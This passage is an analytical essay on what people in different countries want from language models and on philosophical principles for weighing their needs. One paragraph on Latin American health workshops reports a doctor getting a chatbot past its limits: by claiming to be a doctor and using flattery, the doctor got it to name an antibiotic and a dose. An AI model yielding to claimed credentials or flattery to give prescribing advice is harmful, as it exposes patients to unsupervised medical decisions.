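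Classifying people by country can hide other differences. About 16% of the participants in *Many Labs 2* were born outside the country where they took part, and at one site in the United Arab Emirates the share was up to 61%. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that migrants and non-migrants in the American samples responded differently in 12 of 23 experiments. They advise caution about this result because they hadn't planned the analysis and chose only one country. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a sample from a university in Sharjah represents Emiratis.

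A developer with money for one more study may learn more from people in the same country who live very differently from its current users than from students at a foreign university, but that depends on the need. For reading small print on a phone, age probably matters more than nationality, and a retired teacher in Ohio may resemble one in Osaka more closely than a young programmer next door. For pensions, where people live matters a great deal, even within one country, because Ohio and Texas run separate pension schemes for their teachers.

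## What do people outside the United States want from language models?

People outside the United States seem to want help from language models with broadly the same things as Americans do: work, learning, health and personal decisions. Most differences are either in emphasis, such as a stronger interest in learning in South Asia, or too specific to appear in broad categories, such as translating between Urdu and English. But nearly all of the evidence comes from people who already use chatbots. Some of the apparent differences between countries probably reflect who adopts chatbots first and what the models already do well, rather than what people need.

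### What Claude users hope for

The largest study is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer, a version of Claude, asked each person what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then asked what that would make possible in their lives. Software built on Claude then assigned each person to one of nine categories based on what they wanted most.

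| What people most wanted | Everyone | Where it was more common |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence (handing over routine tasks to concentrate on better work) | 18.8% | Similar nearly everywhere |
| Personal transformation (growth, wellbeing, companionship) | 13.7% | East Asia, 19% |
| Life management (schedules, paperwork, mental load) | 13.5% | North America and Oceania |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | East Asia, 15% |
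| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East, Latin America |
| Learning | 8.4% | Central Asia, 14%; South Asia, 13% |

The other three categories were free time (11.1%), solving society's problems (9.4%) and creative work (5.6%).

These regional differences are modest. Only 13% of South Asian users put learning first, for example. The software also gave each person only one category, so a woman in Lahore who wanted to learn accounting to open a shop would count under learning or entrepreneurship, but not both.

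The regional samples also differ greatly in size, with about 23,000 interviews in North America and about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times the population. Two thousand people are still enough for a fairly precise percentage. If 10% of them gave a particular answer, random error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way, compared with 0.4 points in North America. The bigger problem is that all 2,000 had Claude accounts and agreed to be interviewed by Claude.

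Anthropic gives regional counts in thousands, and Central Asia's rounds to zero, so presumably fewer than 500 people there took part. The 14% who named learning could therefore be off by 3 points or more. About half of all the interviews came from North America, Western Europe and Oceania, so the figures for "everyone" give those regions a lot of weight and describe Claude's users rather than the world's population.

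The categories also depend on how far each conversation went. Many people began by talking about productivity and, when Claude asked why, turned to their families. An office worker in Colombia valued AI's help because it left them time to cook with their mother. In East Asia, people often wanted financial independence so that they could support their parents. The software would put these answers in different categories, although both were about doing more for family.

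Answers to a question about magic wands are wants, and most are too general for a developer to act on. A developer can't tell from "learning" which subject or language someone has in mind. Some individual stories are more useful. An entrepreneur in Cameroon needed a payment service that worked in their region and estimated that finding one would have taken a month without AI. An American might never have that problem, because most payment companies serve the United States.

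People agreed more about what they did not want. Unreliable answers were the most common worry, raised by 27% of people and ranked near the top in virtually every region, so making Claude more accurate would address a widely shared complaint. Worries about surveillance varied much more, from 7% in East Asia to 17% in Western Europe.

### What people in four countries ask ChatGPT

How people use a chatbot can differ from what they say they want from it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people for *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Participants downloaded their histories from OpenAI, used a program on their own computers to remove names and contact details, and then uploaded the histories.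 These contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

The researchers sorted the conversations in two ways. They used categories from OpenAI and Anthropic so they could compare their results with the companies' figures. They also had software group similar conversations in each country without preset categories, which produced 36 to 53 topics per country.

| Country | Participants | Share of conversations that were personal | Topics that stood out |
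|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 61.5% | Health, earning money online, programming |
| Nigeria | 243 | 55.0% | Current affairs, religion |
| Brazil | 246 | 63.7% | Health, self-reflection |
| Pakistan | 206 | 55.4% | Urdu–English translation, earning money online, religion |

The remaining conversations were split about evenly between work and coursework.

Conversations in the four countries fell into OpenAI's broad categories in much the same way as conversations in the rest of the world. Practical guidance was the most common category, followed by information seeking and writing, and technical help was somewhat less common than OpenAI reports globally. The countries differed more on narrower topics. Translating between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, at 7.0%. A question about a rash in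 Brazil and a question about prayer in Pakistan could both count as "practical guidance". As with needs, whether people in different countries want the same things depends a good deal on how broadly a researcher describes what they want.

The figures for narrow topics are also less certain, because a few heavy users can affect them more. In Pakistan, 7.2% is around 2,100 conversations from 206 people, and a dozen freelance translators could have produced most of them. Because the software grouped each country's conversations separately, it may have put the same kind of question under one topic in Brazil but several in India. So although self-reflection was among the top five topics only in Brazil, this doesn't show that Indians rarely ask ChatGPT about their lives.

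Clickworker's members are also unusual because they already do paid tasks online, which could explain why so many asked about earning money online. In India and Pakistan, about three-quarters of participants were men and the median ages were 25 and 24. In Brazil most were women, and the median age was 32. Some of the contrast between Brazil and Pakistan may therefore reflect age and gender. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that they can't tell national differences from differences between their samples.

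People in all four countries often told ChatGPT about their own circumstances. By the end of the period, software classed roughly a fifth of conversations as "expressing", meaning that people shared feelings, statements or reflections. This is too high, and a check by hand suggests a figure of about 9%. In the sample that one of the researchers checked, only 35% of the conversations labelled "expressing" deserved the label, and the software had found 78% of all the conversations that deserved it. Of every 100 conversations, then, the software would label about 20, 7 of them correctly, and miss about 2 others.

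The same researcher read 400 of the "expressing" conversations, and almost all contained a practical request. One Nigerian had paid an online seller a large sum, heard nothing since, and wanted to know what to do. Zhou and colleagues' American interviewees similarly had trouble finding information that fitted their own case. The desire for advice about one's own situation, rather than a general explanation, may be one of the most widely shared in these studies, though no one has measured it the same way in each country.

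### Two pictures of India

OpenAI has much more data on India than Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, and its report suggests that Indians use ChatGPT for work more than people elsewhere, while their study suggests the opposite. In OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), about 35% of Indian messages in November 2025 concerned work, compared with around 30% worldwide. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that only 18.5% of their Indian participants' conversations concerned work, compared with a global figure of 27% in Chatterji and colleagues' earlier study.

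Occupation is a better explanation than age for Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's low figure, since few people who do small tasks online also have salaried office jobs. They attribute the figure partly to a young sample with many students, but OpenAI's Indian users are just as young. People aged 18 to 24 send just under half of all messages in India, and about half of the Clickworker participants were between 18 and 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also count conversations, while OpenAI counts messages. Someone fixing a program may send dozens of messages in one conversation, and if work conversations were about 2.4 times as long as others, 18.5% of conversations would be 35% of messages.

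OpenAI's figure isn't complete either, because it leaves out company accounts.

OpenAI reports that Indian users ask about coding nearly three times as much as the global median, and about education and learning nearly twice as much. Indian subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans use the data analysis tool about four times as much. Coding use is highest in Telangana and Karnataka, which contain the technology centres of Hyderabad and Bangalore.

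In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, programming made up 7.6% of Indian conversations, the highest share of the four countries but slightly below the 8.0% for health and wellness, India's largest topic. A developer focusing on what makes India unusual would improve the coding tools, while one focusing on what Indians ask about most might start with health. Neither choice would do much for Indians who have never used ChatGPT.

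### When there is no lawyer or teacher to ask

People may also want different things from a chatbot because they have different alternatives to it. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about how they used language models in law, teaching and journalism. Those in the Global South tended to use models more ambitiously, for complex and valuable tasks, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were usually more cautious. Popken and Raman attribute this to a shortage of professionals, saying that where institutions are overstretched, people have begun to use models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists.

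The explanation makes sense. A person with a good lawyer would compare a chatbot's advice with the lawyer's and might reasonably ignore the chatbot. Someone who can't afford a lawyer would compare the same advice with a guess, and could find it worth having. It could also do them more harm, because nobody would catch a mistake. Popken and Raman make this point about court translations, which save time but can distort a case if the model handles the language badly and no one checks.

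The article's examples support its explanation less well. In Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, a chatbot tells people how to file documents in small claims tribunals. People use it because these tribunals operate without lawyers, not because the country is short of them. Another example is an AI tutor in the United Arab Emirates, also a rich country, which translates lessons between English and Arabic for thousands of students. In South Africa, journalists use models for the modest task of writing up cricket matches and press releases. The clearest case of scarcity counts against the explanation, because in parts of Mexico a whole school may have one computer, and the shortage keeps people from using models at all.

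Popken and Raman interviewed 56 people from three professions in 24 countries, an average of between two and three people per country. That is enough to show that a use exists, but not that it is typical. All the interviewees were professionals, so a teacher may have described what pupils need without any pupil being asked. None of the language-model companies Popken and Raman spoke to had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

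*Designing Safe and Accountable GenAI as a Learning Companion* (2026) reports what Afghan women want from AI when they study. Formal restrictions in Afghanistan have kept women and girls out of education since 2021, and many have turned to studying alone online. Participants wanted AI to act as a mentor that would follow their progress over time, summarise what they had studied and tell them where they were still struggling. A student at an American university might want the same, but would also have lecturers and classmates. The Afghan women had lost theirs and saw AI as only a partial substitute.

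This case also shows why "learning" is a poor description of a need. A chatbot that explains one algebra problem well but starts over the next day would help with homework without doing what these women asked for.

### Why uses differ between countries

The most systematic comparison of countries, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), supports the idea that people in poorer places use chatbots more for learning. It analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The study included up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, so a small country counted about as much as India. It is therefore good for comparing countries but poor for estimating overall use.

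Schooling was the most common main purpose in two-thirds of the countries, and it was more common where incomes were lower. Its correlation with national income was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the ranking of countries by schooling was exactly the reverse of their ranking by income. Leisure was more common in richer countries (0.69), while work was somewhat more common in poorer ones (−0.38).

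Daepp and Slaughter offer three possible explanations. People in poorer countries may need more help with schooling. Students may take up chatbots first, and so make up a larger share of users where few people have started using them. Office workers in rich countries may have been paying for other chatbots, leaving the free one to students and people with time to spare.

Their results give some support to the explanation about students. Among people who ever used Copilot for schooling, 57.8% used it mainly for that, and the pattern was similar in richer and poorer countries. So poorer countries seem to have had more students among their users, rather than students who used Copilot differently. That could still reflect a need, if more students in those countries had no one else to ask. Using Copilot for work was more common in poorer countries, which fits the explanation about paid chatbots,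 since it would be odd if office workers in rich countries had less use for a chatbot.

India provides another reason not to infer people's needs directly from their usage. According to OpenAI, work was the main use of ChatGPT there until early 2025, but by November it accounted for only about 35% of messages. Indians' needs can't have changed that much in less than a year. New kinds of users had probably started using ChatGPT, which had also improved.

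The figures also depend on what models do well, especially which languages they handle well. Daepp and Slaughter found that people in Africa and Asia wrote to Copilot in English much more often than expected from the number of English speakers there. They compared each language's use with models' average scores on an exam available in many languages. Languages other than English were rarely used when the score was below about 65. Above that, use tended to rise with the score. Models averaged 41 in five African languages, and hardly anyone used African languages with Copilot.

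The link could partly run the other way, because a language with few internet users has little text to train on and few people to chat in it. Either way, someone who speaks only Hausa was unlikely to be in the data. The Nigerians who were in it could write English, which most people learn to do at school. Some of Africa's apparent enthusiasm for schooling may arise because chatbots work well only for people who have had a good deal of schooling, so the data leaves out most others. Models have improved in many languages since 2024, so repeating the study could test this.

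Using language models for coding in India follows the location of the technology industry, so it probably reflects a real need among programmers rather than Indians in general. People in Pakistan have an obvious reason to translate between Urdu and English, because they use both in official and working life, and I expect a larger study would find this use again.

 

Interest in learning is harder to explain. Anthropic's interviewees in poorer countries often mentioned teacher shortages and the cost of private tutors, which create a real need, but students and ambitious young professionals are also the people most likely to have a Claude account. To separate the effect of need from the effect of who was sampled, a researcher could compare students of the same age in rich and poor countries and ask what other help they have.

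### People the chat logs leave out

Only two of the studies outside the United States clearly made room for people who do not use chatbots.

| Study | Who took part | Evidence | Open to people who do not use chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users | Interviews about hopes | No |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 ChatGPT users | Chat histories | No |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in India | Messages | No |
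| Daepp and Slaughter | 54,841 Copilot users | Conversations | No |
| Popken and Raman | 56 experts and professionals | Interviews about use at work | Not the focus |
| Peters and colleagues | 108 Latin Americans | Workshops on health | Yes |
| Savoldi and colleagues | 1,906 Italian-speaking adults | Survey | Yes, 373 took part |

Even within one country, people who use AI can see it differently from people who don't. In a U.S. survey, Anthropic found that 70% of people who did not use AI worried about losing jobs to it, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. In Anthropic's worldwide interviews, 18% of interviewees in sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, about twice the share in North America. That difference may reflect who has a Claude account in sub-Saharan Africa more than the views of the region as a whole.

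In the Italian survey, people who had chosen not to use chatbots and people who lacked the knowledge or skills to use them both wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability.

Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, came closest to asking about needs before technology. In May and June 2024 they held eight workshops, with 47 people in Peru, 41 in Argentina and 20 Latin American migrants in Britain. Nearly half the participants were professionals, such as doctors, psychologists and AI researchers. In Peru, community health workers, who visit people at home, helped recruit their neighbours. Participants had to be adults who spoke Spanish and identified as Latin American, but did not have to know anything about AI.

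Nobody discussed chatbots for the first half of each day. The researchers handed out simple drawings of people talking and asked each group to invent a story about the health problem in the picture, so that participants could use their own experience without revealing it. Zhou and colleagues similarly began with "pain points" rather than chatbots.

The stories were mostly about difficulty getting any care. People could not afford medicine or time off work, lived too far from a clinic, or found that it had no supplies or appointments. One participant in Lima said that clinics turn away older people who arrive without a son or daughter. A woman in Huancayo, in the Andes, said that wives often live with their husband's parents, who may see no reason for them to give birth in a health centre. Even excellent advice from a chatbot would not help a pregnant woman much if her mother-in-law decided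 where she gave birth.

Other problems would have been familiar to Americans. In one Argentine group's story, a woman was desperate because her health insurance would not cover a treatment. Zhou and colleagues' interviewees also had trouble with insurance, so this need isn't limited to the United States. However, one invented story can't show how common it is in Argentina.

In the afternoon, participants tried a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which played a character from their story, and discussed what such a chatbot should do. They wanted it to tell people where to go for care and which tests to ask for, to explain things after an appointment, and to help during the long wait for the next one. A participant in Huancayo suggested using WhatsApp because it works on a poor connection. A group in Córdoba wanted help for people with coeliac disease (who can't eat gluten), including where to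 buy suitable food and what it costs.

Participants also wanted limits. Some insisted that a chatbot should never diagnose or prescribe, pretend to be human, or exploit patients' data. Others feared that clinics would use it as a reason to make staff less available, or that a company would use its sympathetic manner to sell things. One doctor in Córdoba easily got past the chatbot's existing limits. It refused to recommend treatment until the doctor mentioned being a doctor, then named an antibiotic and, with a little flattery, a dose. Developers have since replaced that model, but the wish for firm limits doesn't depend on that model.

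ChatGPT users seem less strict about leaving diagnosis to doctors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that health made up 17.3% of Brazilian conversations when they combined related topics. People in several countries described symptoms or asked about medicines. Their use may not reflect what they want, since people can believe that a doctor should make the diagnosis and still ask ChatGPT at night when no doctor is available. Doctors were also well represented in the workshops, and they have professional reasons to want diagnosis left to them.

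The workshops covered only health, and the researchers say openly that they hoped to find a role for chatbots. The workshops also can't show how many people in Peru share any of these needs. But they do describe needs that chat logs would miss, including those of people who would never think to tell a chatbot that the clinic had sent their father away.

Some people never open a general chatbot but use a language model through a health or farming service. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied eight services in seven countries. PROMPTS, a health service in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, reaches about 350,000 women and handles around 1.1 million text messages a month. FarmerChat answers questions from about 15,000 farmers in India and three African countries, in languages including Amharic, Hausa and Odia.

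Farming is not among Anthropic's nine categories of hopes or the ten broad themes that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found in ChatGPT conversations. Farmers' use of FarmerChat suggests that they do have questions, and that farming is missing because few farmers were in either study. But the usage numbers can't show that farming advice is what FarmerChat's users need most, because someone else chose the subject before they sent a message. Dennison and colleagues' interviews can't show this either, because they were with 17 developers and specialists who worked on the services rather than the people who use them.

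## Whose needs should count, and how much?

No developer can work on farmers' questions, teachers' pensions and Urdu translation at once, so some people's needs have to wait. Needs have a stronger claim to attention than wants mainly because going without them harms people, and the size of that harm matters more than whether we call something a need. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh one person's harm against another's, but several rival principles would give people in poorer countries much more weight than their spending does. The exceptions are the views that a company may serve whoever pays it and that a government may favour its own citizens. Responsibility for correcting the imbalance is a separate question, and it probably doesn't fall on one company alone.

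### Why might a need outrank a want?

So far, a need has meant anything a person is worse off without. That definition is too loose for setting priorities, because it includes a rich person's second holiday home. The philosopher David Wiggins offered a narrower account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separated what people need for their particular aims from what they need to avoid harm. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to provide one. Someone with a migraine needs a painkiller whatever their plans are. Wiggins gave the most moral weight to "vital" needs, where the harm would be serious, the person can't adapt to avoid it and hardly anything else would do instead.

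Brian Barry, a sceptic about needs, thought that every claim of need is incomplete until we say what the thing is needed for. Mary might need a hat, for instance, to avoid sunburn. Barry concluded that the claim's moral force comes entirely from the purpose and that the word "need" adds nothing. Wiggins replied that avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means, not a further purpose. When we hear that a baby needs a clean nappy, for example, we don't ask what for.

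Fletcher gives the sceptic some support in *Needing and Necessity*, which compares "needs" with "must". Both express what some standard requires, and the standard can be anything from a person's health to the rules of an election. If the most important needs are whatever people must have to avoid harm, then harm explains why those needs matter, and need isn't a basic idea in ethics. Developers can accept this and ask how much people lose without help with insurance, instead of arguing about whether that help is a true need.

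Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, makes that question more exact. On Colton's account, a person needs something if two conditions hold:

1. Without it, their life would be unsatisfactory for some stretch of time, and worse during that time than with it.
2. Without it, the rest of their life would be worse in total.

The first condition excludes the holiday home, because the owner's life is satisfactory without it. The second excludes things like skipping a painful dental appointment, which would improve tomorrow but spoil the months after it. Colton objects that Wiggins's account would count skipping the appointment as a need, because the patient can avoid harm tomorrow only by skipping it. Colton also allows for risk. People need seat belts even though most journeys end safely, so the full account compares how well life can be expected to go with and without the thing. Similarly, the retired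 teacher can need help with a pension even though a guess might turn out well.

Need also depends on what else is available. Colton imagines someone stranded in a desert at sunset. A campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would save them. On Wiggins's account, this person needs none of the three in particular, because each has substitutes, whereas on Colton's they need any one of them that would make the difference. So a retired teacher with nobody to ask may need a chatbot that knows the pension rules, while a teacher with the same pension whose union provides a good adviser does not.

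How many needs people have depends on where "unsatisfactory" begins. Colton suggests that it covers anything short of a life that is going well. David Miller, whom the Encyclopedia also discusses, sets the bar at a minimally decent life in the person's own society. That bar moves as the society changes, so being able to use a website becomes a need where clinics take bookings only online. Fletcher gives a reason not to set the bar too low, using the example of Felipe, a flourishing man who falls ill and will have years of moderate pain without a transplant. He would still be above any bare minimum, but he surely needs the transplant. With a high bar, though, well-paid programmers have unmet needs too, so a developer who puts needs before wants still has to decide whose needs to meet first.

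Small needs shouldn't always take priority, either. Colton imagines a god who could make someone's good year blissful by letting a stranger's migraine last another five minutes, and thinks that perhaps the god should. In James Griffin's example, a group of scholars would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment, though only the equipment meets a need. It would be odd to insist on the equipment. A developer could likewise be right to improve creative writing for millions of people before sparing a few of them a minor nuisance with a form.

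### Who knows what someone needs?

McLeod (2011) argues in *Knowledge of Need* that people don't feel their needs directly. They feel thirst or pain and infer that they need something. The inference can be wrong, as when a medicine makes someone thirsty who doesn't need water. It can also be incomplete. A person with a sore knee knows that something is wrong, but not whether they need surgery, exercises or a painkiller, and may have to learn this from a doctor.

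On this view, the "pain points" that Zhou and colleagues collected are symptoms. The person who couldn't find a dentist knew a great deal about the booking websites, but someone else might know better how to fix the problem. Other needs have no symptoms; for example, a retired teacher who has never heard of a benefit won't complain about missing it.

If outsiders can know better, they can also impose their own ideas. A developer who is sure that farmers need advice on new seeds might keep sending it to farmers who asked about prices. McLeod sees no evidence that people always feel their own needs and so are the best judges of them, but grants that this would be politically convenient. If it were true, it would rule out this kind of imposition. But people who have gone without something for years may stop asking for it.

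The Encyclopedia describes a better safeguard, which is to include people in need in decisions about what they need and how to provide it. They can then decline the help they are offered. A pension expert has more authority than the teacher on the rules, but the teacher has more authority on how much a steady income matters and whether to take advice from a machine.

### May developers serve those who pay?

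A company could argue that its paying customers come first because their money covers the high cost of training models. What people will pay is also a rough sign of how much a product helps them. If so, a company that pursues revenue will do a lot of good without judging anyone's needs. The Encyclopedia also quotes Adam Smith's point that commerce spares people from depending on others' charity. For example, a farmer who pays $2 a month can take the money elsewhere.

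What people will pay for a product is a weak measure of how much it helps them, because it also depends on how much money they have. A lawyer may pay $40 to save an hour, while a farm labourer can't afford $2 for advice that would save a harvest. A company that follows revenue would prioritise saving the lawyer's hour over saving the harvest.

The company can reply that revenue is only a means, because the lawyer's $40 pays for a model that the labourer will later use for free. That is a good reply for general abilities, but not for the labourer's crops or language if the company never works on them. People on free plans may also contribute conversations to train on.

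### Should everyone count equally?

If needs matter because leaving them unmet causes harm, it is hard to see why the same harm should count for less in Lagos than in London. A developer who accepts this would do whatever prevents the most harm overall, regardless of where people live or what they pay.

Counting people equally is a rule for dividing effort, not for deciding how much effort to make. Many people find it too demanding because billions of people have unmet needs, and a company that took them all on would never finish. Ralph Waldo Emerson expressed this complaint bluntly when urged to help the poor, asking, "Are they my poor?" But a developer with ten researchers for new languages can assign them impartially without hiring a thousand more.

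Small groups have a more serious complaint. If one language has a thousand times as many speakers as another, improving the larger one by the same amount will nearly always do more good in total. Speakers of the smaller language could therefore wait for ever, even though each of them counts as much as anyone else.

### Should the worst off come first?

Help often seems to matter more when it goes to someone who has less. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has argued that for some uses of AI, justice requires particular attention to how they affect the worst-off members of society. The Encyclopedia reports a related argument by Gillian Brock, who imagines people having to agree on fair rules for the whole world from an "original position", in which they don't know who they will turn out to be. Brock thinks they would make sure that everybody's basic needs were met.

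"According to need" can still mean several things. The Encyclopedia imagines two people, one short of 1,000 calories a day and the other short of 500, with only 600 to share between them:

| Rule | First person gets | Second person gets | First is still short of | Second is still short of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in proportion to need | 400 | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| Leave both equally short | 550 | 50 | 450 | 450 |

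Both rules leave a total shortage of 900 calories, so someone who wanted only to minimise unmet need would have no reason to prefer either.

A strict rule of helping the worst off first can also waste effort. A pregnant woman whose in-laws decide where she gives birth may be among the worst off, but a better chatbot might hardly help her. Roger Crisp instead proposes giving extra weight to gains for needier people, but not absolute priority. If one person is twice as needy as another, each unit of help to the needier person counts double.

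Crisp's rule has its own difficulty, because enough small gains can outweigh one large one. Relieving a great many headaches could come before a kidney transplant. Crisp therefore considers trivial needs only after serious ones, and admits that everything then depends on what counts as trivial. Developers have to make this judgment constantly, since language models save millions of people small amounts of time.

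They also have to decide what "worst off" means. The people models serve worst aren't always the people with the hardest lives. Speakers of a small European language may get poor answers in it but live comfortably and read English, while an English speaker in Lagos may have an excellent model but live in poverty. The gravest needs also aren't always the most urgent, a distinction Wiggins drew. A teacher who chooses a pension badly loses money for life but can often take a month to decide, whereas someone with chest pain at night needs an answer immediately.

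### Should everyone affected have a say?

A developer could apply any of these rules without asking anyone. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) starts instead from the idea that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. An essay on New Global Politics points out that getting a share of the benefits isn't enough, because democracy is also about making decisions together fairly. A company might serve farmers very well and still give them no say in what it does next.

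In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026), who leads Cornell University's Global AI Initiative, makes this complaint on behalf of whole countries. He argues that the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in what AI is for and whose needs it serves. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises the essay's figures. Between 2022 and June 2026, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity went to the United States, 10% to China and 18% to all other countries. Three-quarters of the researchers in a study of a leading AI conference worked for employers in the United States or China. These figures show who is in a position to decide, but the conclusion that others should have a say also depends on Warren's starting point.

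It is hard to work out who is affected by a decision, because that depends on what people decide, and they could decide almost anything. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, taken seriously, gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading but objects that the principle then can't settle who belongs in the group that decides, which was its original purpose. It also points out that people with no stake in a decision would lose their vote, and that people with different stakes might not deserve equal votes.

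Some supporters do want influence to grow with a person's stake. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, this version fits best if democracy is a way of adding up interests. Retired teachers would then have more influence than programmers over how a model handles teachers' pensions. But someone would first have to measure the stakes, and that means judging whose needs are greater, which the vote was supposed to settle.

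Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects the call for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI, partly because it rests on weak grounds. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* cites Himmelreich for the view that existing local, national or international political institutions should make these decisions. This view has some appeal because legislatures already exist, and attending meetings takes time that someone who looks after a parent all day doesn't have.

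In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight common arguments against democratising AI, which they consider misconceptions. Fung and Gray also reply that people outside a state may be deeply affected by its decisions but have no democratic way to influence them. An American teacher can vote for politicians who regulate OpenAI, while a Kenyan farmer can vote for politicians who regulate what OpenAI sells in Kenya but has little power over what it builds. International bodies could help, though few can tell a company what to work on. Himmelreich's proposal therefore suits the teacher much better than the farmer.

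### Can a fair process settle it?

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, approach the disagreement through alignment, the work of giving AI systems the right goals or values. Two popular proposals are that a system should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties in many settings. A developer who wants a system to be helpful still has to decide whether it should help the programmer or the farmer. They also argue that both proposals neglect the need to justify what a system does to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about what is valuable. They would instead have AI systems follow principles chosen through a fair process.

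*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task in alignment is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true ones. Applied to needs, this would mean that a developer has to be able to explain its priorities to the people who lose out, in terms they could accept, but doesn't have to prove that the worst off come first.

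But somebody must decide whom to include in a process before it can start, which seems to raise the original question again. Gabriel and Keeling could answer that people can recognise an unfair process without agreeing on a perfect one. For example, a panel made up only of paying subscribers is a poor way to decide how much non-subscribers matter. Developers can't claim that they already have a fair process, either. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourced moral judgments, training on people's preferences and written constitutions for AI, and find that none of them gives a system political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree.

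*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, adds that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. A developer who always worked on the strongest claim might never reach the second strongest, whereas a lottery that gave stronger claims better odds would sometimes select it.

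### May a government favour its own citizens?

Citizens pay taxes to their government, obey its laws and, in many countries, elect it. According to one view in the Encyclopedia, this relationship means a state must meet a wide range of its own citizens' needs, including expensive medical treatment, but owes outsiders help only when lives are at risk, as in a famine. On this view, the U.S. government could fund a test of how well models explain American pensions before funding one on Kenyan farming.

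The arrangement looks fair if every government can do the same for its own people, but much less fair when most of the new computing capacity is in one country. Some philosophers therefore argue that when a state can't meet its citizens' needs, other states have a duty to fill the gap. A defender of favouring citizens could accept part of this, since a rich government could spend its budget at home without blocking other countries' access to models and chips.

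An American company can't simply use the government's argument for putting Americans first. Americans didn't elect OpenAI, and Indians pay it too. If OpenAI puts Americans first, it needs another reason, such as that they pay more.

### One model, several verdicts

The choice of principle can change the verdict on a model even when everyone agrees how well it works. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, devised a score that shows how. For each language, they divide a system's performance by the best possible performance, which gives a benefit between 0 and 1. They then weight each language by its number of speakers, raised to a power between 0 and 1:

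**a group's weight = (its size raised to the power) ÷ (the sum of all groups' sizes, each raised to the same power)**

**score = the sum, over all groups, of (a group's weight × its benefit)**

A power of 1 counts every person equally, while a power of 0 counts every group equally, however small. The sum can also use other weights, such as each group's share of revenue.

Suppose a developer has two groups of users. In the first, 300 million people pay $40 each and get a benefit of 0.9 from Model A. In the second, 1,500 million people pay $2 each and get a benefit of 0.4. The first group brings in $12 billion and the second $3 billion, so their revenue weights are 80% and 20%. Model A's weighted score is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.80. Model B gives both groups 0.65.

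| Invented example | First group's weight | Second group's weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| By group (power 0) | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| In between (power 0.5) | 31% | 69% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| By person (power 1) | 17% | 83% | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Model A is clearly better if we weight people by revenue and clearly worse if we count everyone equally. A government that cared only about the first group would also choose Model A, while someone who looked only at the worse-served group would choose Model B, by 0.65 to 0.4. People who count everyone equally and people who put the worst off first can therefore agree on Model B without resolving their disagreement about how to weigh people's needs.

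The weights also affect which improvements a developer chooses to make next. Suppose the same budget could raise Model A's benefit by 0.05 for the first group or by 0.1 for the second. With revenue weights, the first option adds 0.04 to the score and the second adds 0.02. With equal weight per person, the first option adds less than 0.01 and the second adds 0.08.

Counting by group requires someone to decide what a group is. If the second group were divided into five language communities of 300 million people each, counting all six communities equally would lower Model A's score from 0.65 to 0.48, though nobody's experience had changed. Counting by person avoids this problem.

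Weighting each group by its size raised to a power between 0 and 1 is a compromise that protects small groups, but it makes some people count more than others. With a power of 0.5, each speaker of a language with 200,000 speakers counts about 32 times as much as each speaker of a language with 200 million. This needs a justification, which might be that the small language would otherwise die out or that nobody else will ever serve it.

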